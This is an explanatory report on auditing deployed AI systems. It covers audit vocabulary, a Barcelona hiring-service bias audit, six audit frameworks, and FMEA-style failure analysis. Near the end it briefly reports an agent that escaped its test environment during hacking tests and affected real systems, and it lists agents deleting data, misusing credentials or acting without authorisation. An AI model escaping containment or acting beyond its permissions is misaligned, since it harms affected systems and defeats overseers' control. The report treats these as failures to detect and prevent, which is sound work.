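# Responsible AI Audits of Deployed Systems: Failure Modes, Evidence and the Governance Document

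## What an audit of a deployed AI system is

An AI audit examines an AI system against stated standards and is done by people independent enough of its builders to report whatever they find. Companies, regulators, journalists and academics conduct audits of systems that rank job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or choose what appears in a social media feed. A *responsible AI* audit focuses on how a system could harm people or break its operator's commitments.

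In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), University of Pennsylvania computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces auditing to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. An early software audit concerned SABRE, American Airlines' booking system for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed flights missing from SABRE's search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president more or less replied that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights, and the Board eventually banned "display bias".

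### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

*Auditing AI*, an open-access MIT Press book by a group of researchers writing as the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). An auditor therefore needs something to judge the system against, which auditors call a criterion. It can be a law, a technical standard or a promise in the vendor's brochure.

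The rest of the vocabulary comes from older kinds of auditing. In *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an auditor gathers verifiable evidence and compares it with the criteria. The result is a finding, which records whether what was audited meets the criteria. An operator who has to repair something also needs to know what caused the gap and how it affects people.

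ISO's definition also includes the word "independent", which the quoted MIT Press wording lacks. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, treat independence as central, but they accept an audit by employees of the company that built the system if those employees work separately from the engineering team. Diakopoulos would rather call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance". The main audit frameworks differ on how much separation is enough.

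An *evaluation* is a broader category than an audit. A developer who runs a benchmark on a new model is evaluating it, even if they have no particular use in mind and answer to no one. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues excluded abstract studies of fairness and studies of toy models that researchers had trained themselves from their survey of audits. An audit needs a concrete target and some prospect that its result will inform a judgement about that target.

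An *impact assessment* usually comes before the system runs, and the organisation responsible for the system usually writes it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists a Canadian directive under which federal institutions answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before an automated decision system goes into production. The answers forecast the system's risks and set out a plan for mitigating them, and an auditor can later check both against what happened. The distinction between impact assessments and audits is not strict, since Cen and Alur count the impact assessments in European data protection law as internal audits.

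*Certification* is a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria set in advance, according to a definition cited in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). An independent evaluation therefore has to come first. An audit can end in a certificate or in a list of faults.

People in the field use these terms more loosely than the distinctions above suggest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" for a review of both technology and process, and "audit" for a review of the technology alone, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. A reader should therefore check a document's criteria and who paid its author before inferring anything from the word "audit" in its title.

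### Why the unit is the system and not the model

A deployed AI system consists of a model, which turns inputs into outputs, and the data, software, interface, staff and rules through which an organisation uses that model on real cases. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a review by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of responsible AI measures target the model and 3% target the full system. It also reports that some auditors presented a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system.

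Davis and colleagues cite as a warning the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to analyses of the crashes, the causes were control software that went into service without adequate review and pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. A test of the software alone would not assess the pilots' training.

A hiring service in Barcelona is an example of the same thing in an AI setting. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers to employers using TalentClue, a commercial search platform. An analyst turns the employer's vacancy into filters and keywords, runs the search, reviews the profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidate and vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

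Galdón-Clavell found a gap between men and women by splitting the shortlisting stage by type of job. An auditor who compared only the overall totals would have passed the service, because women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. For vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, was 0.786, just under the 0.80 that US employment guidelines treat as a warning sign. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs, and there was no such gap for low-paid or part-time jobs.

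None of this is visible in the platform's matching software, and an auditor who had the code would still miss much of it. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do, which keywords they use, or which candidates a search leaves out. The vendor did not disclose its matching logic to the agency or the auditors. Failures can also occur in more basic parts of a system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) includes data collection pipelines, logging and service uptime among the things an auditor of a running system should examine.

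### Who audits, and when

Three groups audit deployed AI systems. Internal auditors work for the organisation that builds or operates the system. Contracted auditors work for a firm that the organisation hires. Outside investigators, such as journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators, have no contract with the organisation. This report uses these plain names because the technical terms vary across the literature. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) classes auditors as first, second or third party, while other papers use "internal" and "external" in conflicting ways.

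| Who does the work | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Birhane and colleagues | Cen and Alur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own staff | first party | internal | internal |
| A firm the organisation hires | second party | internal | external |
| Someone with no contract | third party | external | third party |

ISO adds another usage: its "second party" is a customer or other interested party, typically one auditing a supplier.

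Internal auditors have the most access to a system but publish the least about it. One of the few internal results to reach the newspapers came from Amazon, which abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Contracted auditors can also get deep access. The candidate-screening company pymetrics hired researchers who examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. Critics objected that the company was marketing the result as a "third-party audit" when it had paid for the study and its own employees were among the authors. Outside investigators have no such tie to the company, but they get little access. Even so, the news organisation ProPublica showed that a risk score sold to courts wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

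Funding terms can limit what an audit examines even when nobody interferes with the findings. Galdón-Clavell's funding restricted the Barcelona audit to bias and fairness, so the team did not measure privacy or governance, although it had identified both as possible risks.

Before an AI system launches, auditors can only test how it would behave, though that is still the sensible time to look for rare and severe failures. After launch, they can examine the record of what it did to real people, whether once, at intervals or continuously. Outside investigators mostly audit systems after launch, because before then they need an invitation or a law that gives them access.

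A single audit after launch can also mislead. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention in between. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Halving everyone's chances would alone have cut the gap to just over three points, so something else probably changed, but the aggregate data cannot show what.

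### Symptom, mechanism and harm

Engineers have standard terms for how things go wrong. When milk turns sour two days early because the fridge isn't staying cold, the sour milk is a symptom, a sign of trouble that could have several causes. The fridge's failure to stay cold is the *failure mode*. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a failure mode as the manner in which failure occurs and gives the example of a valve that "does not open". Engineers can identify a failure mode by asking which function the thing has lost.

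Chicken stored in a fridge at twelve degrees is a *hazard*. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. In this example, the worst case is that someone eats the chicken, and the food poisoning is the *harm*. A *safeguard* prevents the failure, detects it or limits its effects. An alarm that sounds above five degrees is a safeguard, and sniffing the chicken is a weaker one. A hazard does not require a broken part, since a working fridge will also keep chicken at twelve degrees if someone sets the dial too warm. Similarly, in many failures of AI systems, the model does exactly what its builders trained it to do.

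The remaining term is *mechanism*, the chain of events that leads from a fault to a harm. Suppose the rubber seal on a fridge door has perished. Warm air leaks in, the motor cannot keep up, the food warms and someone falls ill. Reliability engineers often use "mechanism" only for the early part of such a chain. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, for instance, classes corrosion as a failure mechanism and never a failure mode, because "corrosion" does not describe a lost function. An auditor concerned with people has to follow the chain all the way to the harm. Knowing the mechanism also lets the auditor predict that the fridge will do worst in hot weather and that a new thermostat will not fix it.

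Many risk registers include the sentence "The model may be biased," which is too vague to disprove or act on. A more specific sentence, which fits a well-known case in American health care, is "The model predicts spending instead of illness, so patients who receive less care score too low." It gives the cause, which is the quantity the builders chose to predict, and identifies the people affected, who are as ill as others but have less money spent on them.

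The explanation can also be tested. An auditor can compare how ill patients with the same score are, and if those who receive less care are no sicker than the rest, the explanation is probably wrong. It also suggests a repair, which is to train the model to predict a measure of health. Collecting more data on the neglected patients would help little, because more records of low spending would train the model to make the same error. A failure mode is *mechanistic* when an auditor can state it in this form.

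Many careful audits do not get that far. Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over in the Barcelona records, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The service may have failed to register them, searches or employers' requirements may have screened them out, or someone may have cut them from the dataset before the auditors saw it. If they were cut from the dataset, their absence is not evidence of how the service treats older people. The gender gaps could also come from who registers, how TalentClue filters or what analysts choose, and Galdón-Clavell says that the data cannot separate these explanations. The gaps are well measured and deserve attention, but the agency cannot tell from them whether to retrain its analysts or change its software.

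In an audit, "mechanistic" refers to causal explanation at the level of the whole system, including its staff and rules. The word has a narrower meaning elsewhere in AI research, where mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations the parts of a neural network perform. Looking inside the network is one possible source of evidence for an audit's causal explanation, and sometimes a good one. Diakopoulos gives the example of an auditor who uses a language model's weights to check whether further training removes its guardrails. For the health-care sentence, the builders' description of what the model predicts would be more useful than its weights.

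Evidence for a mechanism comes from several places, and each bears on a different part of the chain:

- Design analysis works through the system's components and the people who direct it to list how each could fail, before anyone has seen it happen.
- Case reports describe failures in comparable systems that somebody has already traced to a cause.
- Controlled tests change one input or condition at a time and record whether the output changes with it, within whatever access the auditor has.
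- Operating records such as logs, overrides and complaints show how often a failure occurs in real use, and to whom.
- Documents reveal what the builders and operators intended, and what they promised.
- Interviews bring out what staff actually do, which in Barcelona would have included the keywords that nobody wrote down.

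## The main audit frameworks and where they differ

Six frameworks differ on what evidence an auditor should collect, what to judge it against and who should see the result. SMACTR and the criterion audit are step-by-step audit procedures. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describe how an organisation should manage its AI, and auditors also use them as criteria. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on those who make and use certain systems. The AI Assurance Levels, which apply only to developers of the most capable models, grade how much confidence an audit can justify.

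### SMACTR: an audit by the company's own staff

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) presents SMACTR, a framework for companies that want to find a product's harms before releasing it. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. SMACTR is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees carries them out during development and judges the product against the company's own AI principles. The team's findings can lead the company to drop the project.

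The paper illustrates the stages with an imaginary consultancy whose principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client, a photo-booth company, wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Another wants a child-abuse screening tool similar to ones already in use.

In *scoping*, the auditors barely examine the system itself. They read the product team's requirements, look for similar systems elsewhere, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed and how badly. The worst case for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer, while for the screening tool it is a child's death or the needless break-up of a family.

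In *mapping*, the auditors work out who built what and interview them, partly because decisions that each make sense locally, such as the choice of a dataset, can combine badly. They also begin an FMEA, the engineering method that lists how each part could fail and with what effect. The photo booth now looks less harmless, because its failures would fall mainly on autistic people and on people whose culture does not expect a smile in a formal photograph. The screening tool could raise false alarms, which would overwhelm staff and might separate families that could have recovered, or it could miss a case and leave a child injured or dead.

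*Artifact collection* is a check that the paperwork exists. The auditors want a model card, which describes what a model is for and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what is in it. If the product team never wrote them, the auditors can demand them late or write them themselves. The photo booth's model card warns that someone might mistake a smile for happiness. Its datasheet describes CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which about 78% of the faces are 45 or younger and skin tone splits roughly 86 to 14. (The paper labels the larger share darker-skinned, which looks like a slip.)

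In *testing*, the auditors try to trigger the failures on the FMEA list. They might show the smile detector pictures chosen to confuse it, and give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether it associates race or poverty with abuse. They then rate each risk high, middle or low by combining its severity with its likelihood, which they estimate from how often the failure occurred in these tests. This estimate is weak because testers trying to break a system will see more failures than ordinary customers do, or different ones.

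In *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo-booth company could retrain the model on more varied faces and change the product so that the smile trigger stays off until a customer turns it on. The screening project might stall, or the consultancy might cancel it. Everything goes into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, which the auditors summarise in a report.

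Both clients are invented, so the paper shows what SMACTR makes people write down, but not whether it catches faults that an ordinary product review would miss. Raji and colleagues also recommend attacking products already on the market and updating the FMEA with the results. But none of the five stages covers logs, overrides or complaints, so the auditor of a deployed system would have to add them.

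### The criterion audit: an outside opinion on compliance

In financial auditing, an outside accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow agreed rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI. The auditor turns a law or standard into a list of conditions, each specific enough to check against evidence, and decides whether the system meets all of them. The list is public, so readers can see what a pass means. All the authors work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, so they have both practical experience and a commercial interest.

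The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns what the system is and how people use it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the documents are true, for example by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may correct factual errors beforehand.
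5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

Lam and colleagues prefer audits in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the company's work. They argue that auditors who run their own tests are no longer independent enough to judge whether those tests were good. They concede that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

Their worked example has 14 criteria for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, including the company's reasons for how it defines a good outcome for a candidate. Three require that someone is accountable for bias and carries out that role. The last three require a risk assessment. The law requires only the calculation, but a correctly calculated ratio can still measure the wrong thing.

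Suppose a hiring tool displays candidates in pages and recruiters mostly contact the people on page one. A selection rate that ignores page order would not show that candidates on later pages lose out. In the example, the company's risk assessment has already identified the page effect, and the auditor who reads it alerts the colleague checking the numbers. This is a good example of a mechanism outside the model, but the procedure relies on the company to identify it. If the risk assessment left it out, the audit would catch it only if the auditor noticed it.

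### NIST and ISO: how an organisation manages its AI

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, applies to any sector and groups risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities. *Map* covers what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. *Measure* covers testing and tracking, and *Manage* covers what the organisation does about the results, including whether to go ahead with the system.

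The functions are divided into 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for. One is that experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments of it. Another is that the organisation documents the risks that remain for buyers and users. NIST issues no certificates and deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. An auditor can work down the list, but the outcomes are worded so broadly that two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company has achieved one.

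In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks that such systems create or worsen. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for revising the main framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Auditors who use NIST's outcomes as criteria should therefore record which version of the framework they used.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. The organisation must assess and treat its risks, consider how its systems affect individuals and society, audit itself at planned intervals and have senior managers review the results. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex. If it fails to meet a requirement, it must find the cause and stop the problem recurring.

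Two more standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing the impact of a single AI system. The organisation describes the system, its data, its setting, the people it affects, and what happens when the system fails or people misuse it. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the outside bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds requirements about AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying bodies, which forbids them to advise a client on the management system they certify. A certifying body first reviews the client's documents and readiness, then checks what the client does in practice. It returns at least once a year and repeats the full audit in the third year.

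### The EU AI Act: duties and dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. According to the text on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must first identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate those risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, add any that emerge from monitoring after sale, and adopt measures against them. It must also judge that the residual risk is acceptable.

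A conformity assessment checks, before a system is sold, that it meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone uses, the provider does this itself by comparing its quality management and technical documentation with the Act and signing a declaration. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, notes that among the listed stand-alone high-risk uses, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, such as those that claim to recognise emotions. A company that sells CV-sorting software therefore needs no outside auditor. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product.

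Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as education or housing, and certain others such as banks and insurers. The deployer describes how it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, which staff will oversee it, and what it will do if that harm occurs, then notifies the national authority. Of the Act's requirements, this assessment is the closest to an audit of a system in its setting, but it is a forecast made by the deployer itself.

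None of these duties applies yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the start date for stand-alone uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

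Systems already in use are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. For example, a hiring tool put on the market before December 2027 will face those duties only after such a change. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For several years, many of the systems an auditor might examine will therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, and the auditor can use those rules only as a voluntary criterion.

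Raposo (2026), a critic who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they mainly buy time. That fits Article 9, which the amendment does not change. But one of the smaller changes is useful to auditors. When a company takes over the provider's role, for instance by turning a general-purpose tool into a hiring system, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Where the duty applies, an auditor of the new system will be able to ask for that information.

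### AI Assurance Levels: how much an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the few companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best, and calls for outside auditors to examine each company as a whole. An audit can be right about one product and still mislead, for example if the company's own staff use a version with fewer restrictions. An audit of any deployed system can also go out of date when an engineer loosens a filter or connects a new tool.

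The paper defines four levels. At level 1, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The team mostly sends inputs and studies outputs, and takes the company's statements largely on trust. It could find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, but it would miss a gap between the documents and what staff do. Level 2 takes months. The auditors also conduct interviews, review internal records, repeat some of the company's tests, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. They could catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a sustained deception.

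Level 3 means years of continuous access to everything, and level 4 is meant to convince even a rival government that nobody is cheating. In January 2026 the paper considered only level 1 achievable. It expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year and guessed that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, run from $300,000–600,000 for level 1 to several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits.

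A job agency or hospital has no use for most of this, but it could copy the paper's practice of listing what an audit at each level cannot detect. In Barcelona, that list would have included any filtering of candidates by age or sex.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | What auditors examine | Criterion | Evidence | Who audits | What becomes public | Causal account of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
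| SMACTR | One system and the process that built it | The company's principles | Interviews, design documents, FMEA, tests | A dedicated team of employees | Nothing by default | Partly, through the FMEA |
| Criterion audit | One system and its governance | A law or standard, as a public list of conditions | The company's documents and tests, after checks by the auditor | An independent outsider | Result for each criterion, outcome and opinion | No |
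| NIST framework | The organisation and its systems | 72 voluntary outcomes | The organisation decides | Anyone, preferably including people who did not build the system | Nothing by default | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | The standard's requirements | Records, interviews, samples of practice | Employees, then a certifying body | The certificate and its scope | Only for departures from the standard |
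| EU AI Act | One high-risk system and its provider's quality management | The Act and technical standards | Technical documentation, tests, monitoring after sale | The provider in most stand-alone uses, an outside body in some cases | An entry in an EU database for many systems | Only after the provider learns of a serious risk |
| AI Assurance Levels | The company, through one or more systems | The company's claims and policies, law, industry practice | From test access at level 1 to full access at level 3 | Outside experts | A summary or redacted report | No |

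None of the six frameworks focuses mainly on the system's effects on people. The criterion audit comes closest when its conditions include selection rates, and the AI Act's monitoring duty should eventually produce similar figures. The Barcelona audit differed from all six by starting with five years of outcomes.

The last column matters most for anyone who has to repair a system, because an auditor could satisfy any of these frameworks and still report a gap that nobody can explain. SMACTR's FMEA links a failure to its cause and effect, but the company can complete the analysis without testing whether it has identified the right cause. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to look for causes only when it departs from the standard, and a model that accurately predicts the wrong quantity may not count as a departure.

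### What a management certificate can show about one product

When a company that sells hiring software holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certifying body has checked that the company assesses its risks, assigns responsibility and corrects its mistakes. The body checked only a sample, which may have come from a different product. A customer can't tell from the certificate whether the software treats women fairly. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits a certified company from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

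The certificate still matters, though. A product test describes the version tested, and Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Whether anyone notices depends on how the company is run. Similarly, Lam and colleagues included governance in their criteria because they doubt that a bias calculation is reliable when nobody at the company is accountable for it.

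A management-system certificate is some evidence that a company would find and fix a fault, but very little evidence that a particular product has none. An auditor of the Barcelona service's management system could have objected that nobody recorded the analysts' filters and keywords, even without knowing whether women were worse off. But the auditor would have had no reason to calculate the impact ratios that revealed the gap.

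European lawmakers seem to have reached a similar view, because an outside body that assesses a biometric system under the AI Act must examine both the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. A customer can do something similar with little effort. The certificate's scope shows whether it covers the hiring software. If it does, the company should have an impact assessment on file, and the customer can ask for that and the test results for the current version.

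The frameworks also differ on how long a result lasts. An ISO certificate runs for three years, with yearly visits. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically if any of those conditions fails. That seems the soundest rule for a system whose settings change every week, but a small operator may have nobody to watch for the changes.

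### Company principles or the law

Raji and colleagues used company principles as audit criteria because there were no universal standards in 2020. At least 63 initiatives had published such principles by then, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that they are vague and hold nobody to account. However, principles can cover harms that the law does not. A photo booth that does not photograph people unless they smile may break no law, but it violates any ordinary promise of fairness. The obvious objection is that the company chooses the criteria for its own audit and can change them.

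A law is public and applies to competitors too, so outsiders can compare one audit with another. But any gaps in the law carry over to the audit. The New York law requires an employer to have a recent audit of its hiring tool and publish a summary, but the tool does not have to pass. Lam and colleagues complain that the law specifies how to disclose impact ratios but requires no one to reduce a disparity. They added six criteria on governance and risk assessment, so even their legal audit relies partly on the auditor's idea of good practice. A company that dislikes the extra criteria can look for an auditor who leaves them out.

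Neither source of criteria settles how large a disparity is too large. Raji and colleagues raise the question but don't answer it. NIST lets the organisation decide its own tolerance, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets it set its own risk criteria. Under the AI Act, the provider tests against thresholds it defines in advance. US employment guidelines are unusual in giving a numerical threshold, 0.80. In practice, the organisation under audit may set its own pass mark even when the wording of the criterion comes from law.

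An auditor can reduce the problem by using both sources, stating which one each finding rests on, and agreeing on the pass mark before anyone sees the results. The source matters because a legal breach is a different finding from a broken promise, and different departments may have to act on them.

Auditors also need a way to report that they could not reach a conclusion. Financial auditors have four standard opinions, including the disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion and explains why. Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent. The rules for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, define three outcomes: positive, positive with comments, and negative. None of these would suit the unexplained absence of people over 55 from the Barcelona records.

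### Inside or outside auditors

The case for internal auditors is that they have more access and can act earlier. According to Raji and colleagues, outside auditors can see only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Employees can see all of it, talk to the engineers and intervene before anyone gets hurt. They can also change how the company builds its next product, which an outsider who arrives after launch is unlikely to do.

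The reply is that neither advantage depends on who employs the auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers. They propose similar arrangements for AI, such as work on company premises, monitored laptops and confidentiality agreements with real penalties. A contract can also give an outside auditor access before launch. But these arrangements cost money, and many operators lack the power to demand access from their suppliers. Barcelona Activa, for example, could not get its vendor's matching logic.

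The argument for outside auditors is that they are independent. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. An employee who finds a serious fault a week before launch has to report it to people who may control that employee's pay and promotion.

But the company under audit often pays the outside auditor. Lam and colleagues count such an auditor as independent if there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest, but they also explain why the market discourages those safeguards. Little prevents an auditing firm from making its audits easy to pass, and companies can shop around for a favourable opinion. A firm that adopts stricter rules than the law requires may lose clients. Lam and colleagues compete for this business themselves, so they know the market first-hand but also have a commercial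 interest in it.

Brundage and colleagues propose remedies that go beyond using external auditors. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. At level 3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States.

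Independence affects how auditors work as well as their contracts. The criterion audit keeps the auditor at a distance by leaving the tests to the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures, because an auditor who only confirms the company's choices may never learn what those measures missed. Their position is stronger when the auditor suspects a particular mechanism. For the hiring tool with page-one bias, checking the company's arithmetic more carefully would not help if the company had measured the wrong step.

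Raji et al. and Lam et al. base their arguments on other industries and on experience, and neither paper compares internal and external auditors on the same system. Both would allow a division of labour in which internal auditors work early and keep thorough records, and external auditors later check those records and run their own tests. This works only if the external auditors receive the records, and SMACTR lets the company withhold them.

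## Finding possible failures by analysing the design

An auditor can identify many possible failures before they happen by studying what each part of a system does and which people or components control others. Engineers have long examined aircraft, reactors and medical devices this way, and researchers have begun to apply two of their methods to AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which auditors using the SMACTR framework begin in the mapping stage, traces how the failure of one part could lead to harm. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the people, software and organisations that could have prevented it.

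### FMEA, step by step

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, on projects that include the Apollo missions and the space shuttle. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied it to a text-to-image system, which produces pictures from a written description. Before training such a system, developers usually filter the training data to remove sensitive records. An FMEA of that filter has six steps:

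1. The analysts divide the system into parts, or a process into steps, and write down what each one is for. The filter's function is to keep sensitive records out of the training data.
2. They list the failure modes. A function can be absent, partial, excessive or different from what anyone intended. The filter could be missing altogether, let some sensitive records through, or remove harmless records too.
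3. They describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10. If the filter is missing, the system might reproduce sensitive information in its output, which scores 10.
4. They identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur. Here the cause is that nobody required the developers to filter the data, and it scores 4.
5. They note what would reveal the failure and score detection, where 10 means that people are least likely to notice. The developers check the filtering before they start training, so detection scores 2.
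6. They multiply the three scores into a *risk priority number*, which lies between 1 and 1,000. For the missing filter it is 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. The analysts then recommend repairs, starting with the highest numbers.

The detection scale is easy to reverse by accident, because a high score means poor detection. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it the wrong way round. Anyone who followed that description would move obvious failures up the list and hidden ones down.

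The sixth step is much weaker than the first five, which produce something close to the causal statements an audit needs. For example, "Nobody required a filter, so sensitive records entered the training data and the system may reproduce them" gives a cause, a failure and an effect, and an auditor can check each.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

The three scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as measurements. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, though nobody has established that it is twice as bad.

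Suppose one failure could kill someone (severity 10), rarely occurs (2) and is fairly easy to notice (3). Its number is 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A second failure is moderate, with a number of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team that works from the highest number down will repair the moderate failure before the lethal one. If someone on the team thinks the lethal failure is slightly harder to notice and scores detection at 4, its number rises to 80 and the order reverses. A trivial failure can also tie with a lethal one, since 1 × 6 × 10 = 60.

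Something similar happens in the text-to-image analysis. Rismani and colleagues scored the missing filter at 80, but gave 112 (8 × 7 × 2) to a filter that removes too much and leaves the developers short of training data. A filter that lets some sensitive records through scored 315, so the ranking does give weight to leaks, but it places a shortage of data above having no filter. They offered the table only as an illustration of the method, but a busy team with a similar table would probably set its priorities by the scores.

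An auditor can use the table without multiplying the scores. A simple rule is to read the severity column first and require a response to every failure that could seriously hurt someone, however rare the team thinks it is. The team can then use the other two scores to help rank the less severe failures.

### A version of FMEA for AI systems

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI, including agents, which are models that plan tasks and use software tools. Their summary table has no numerical scores. It sorts failures into four levels:

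- At the component level, the model, its data or the computers that run it go wrong.
- At the level of the operational loop, an agent picks the wrong tool, trusts an outdated memory or fails to stop.
- At the level of conduct, an agent does something that nobody authorised.
- At the level of networks and governance, agents pass errors to one another or the people in charge fail to oversee them.

A serious incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that, during testing of agents' hacking skills, escaped its test environment, went beyond the intended limits and affected real systems. The incident also exposed weak oversight of the test.

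Five of the table's twelve rows, in plainer words, are:

| Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions drift away from those in training | New users, sensors, policies or documents | More errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitoring, fresh tests, more cautious handling of cases |
| Overconfidence | A training objective that does not match the task, poor estimates of uncertainty | Confident answers that turn out wrong | Recalibration, automating only some cases, passing others to a person |
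| Unsafe action by an agent | Ambiguous instructions, too many permissions, a mistaken target | Attempts to delete data or use credentials, actions outside the task | Minimum permissions, an independent check before each action, a way to undo it |
| Outdated or planted memories | Stored information that never expires, contradictions that nobody resolves | Unsupported statements that keep coming back | Filtering what enters memory, expiry dates, deletion |
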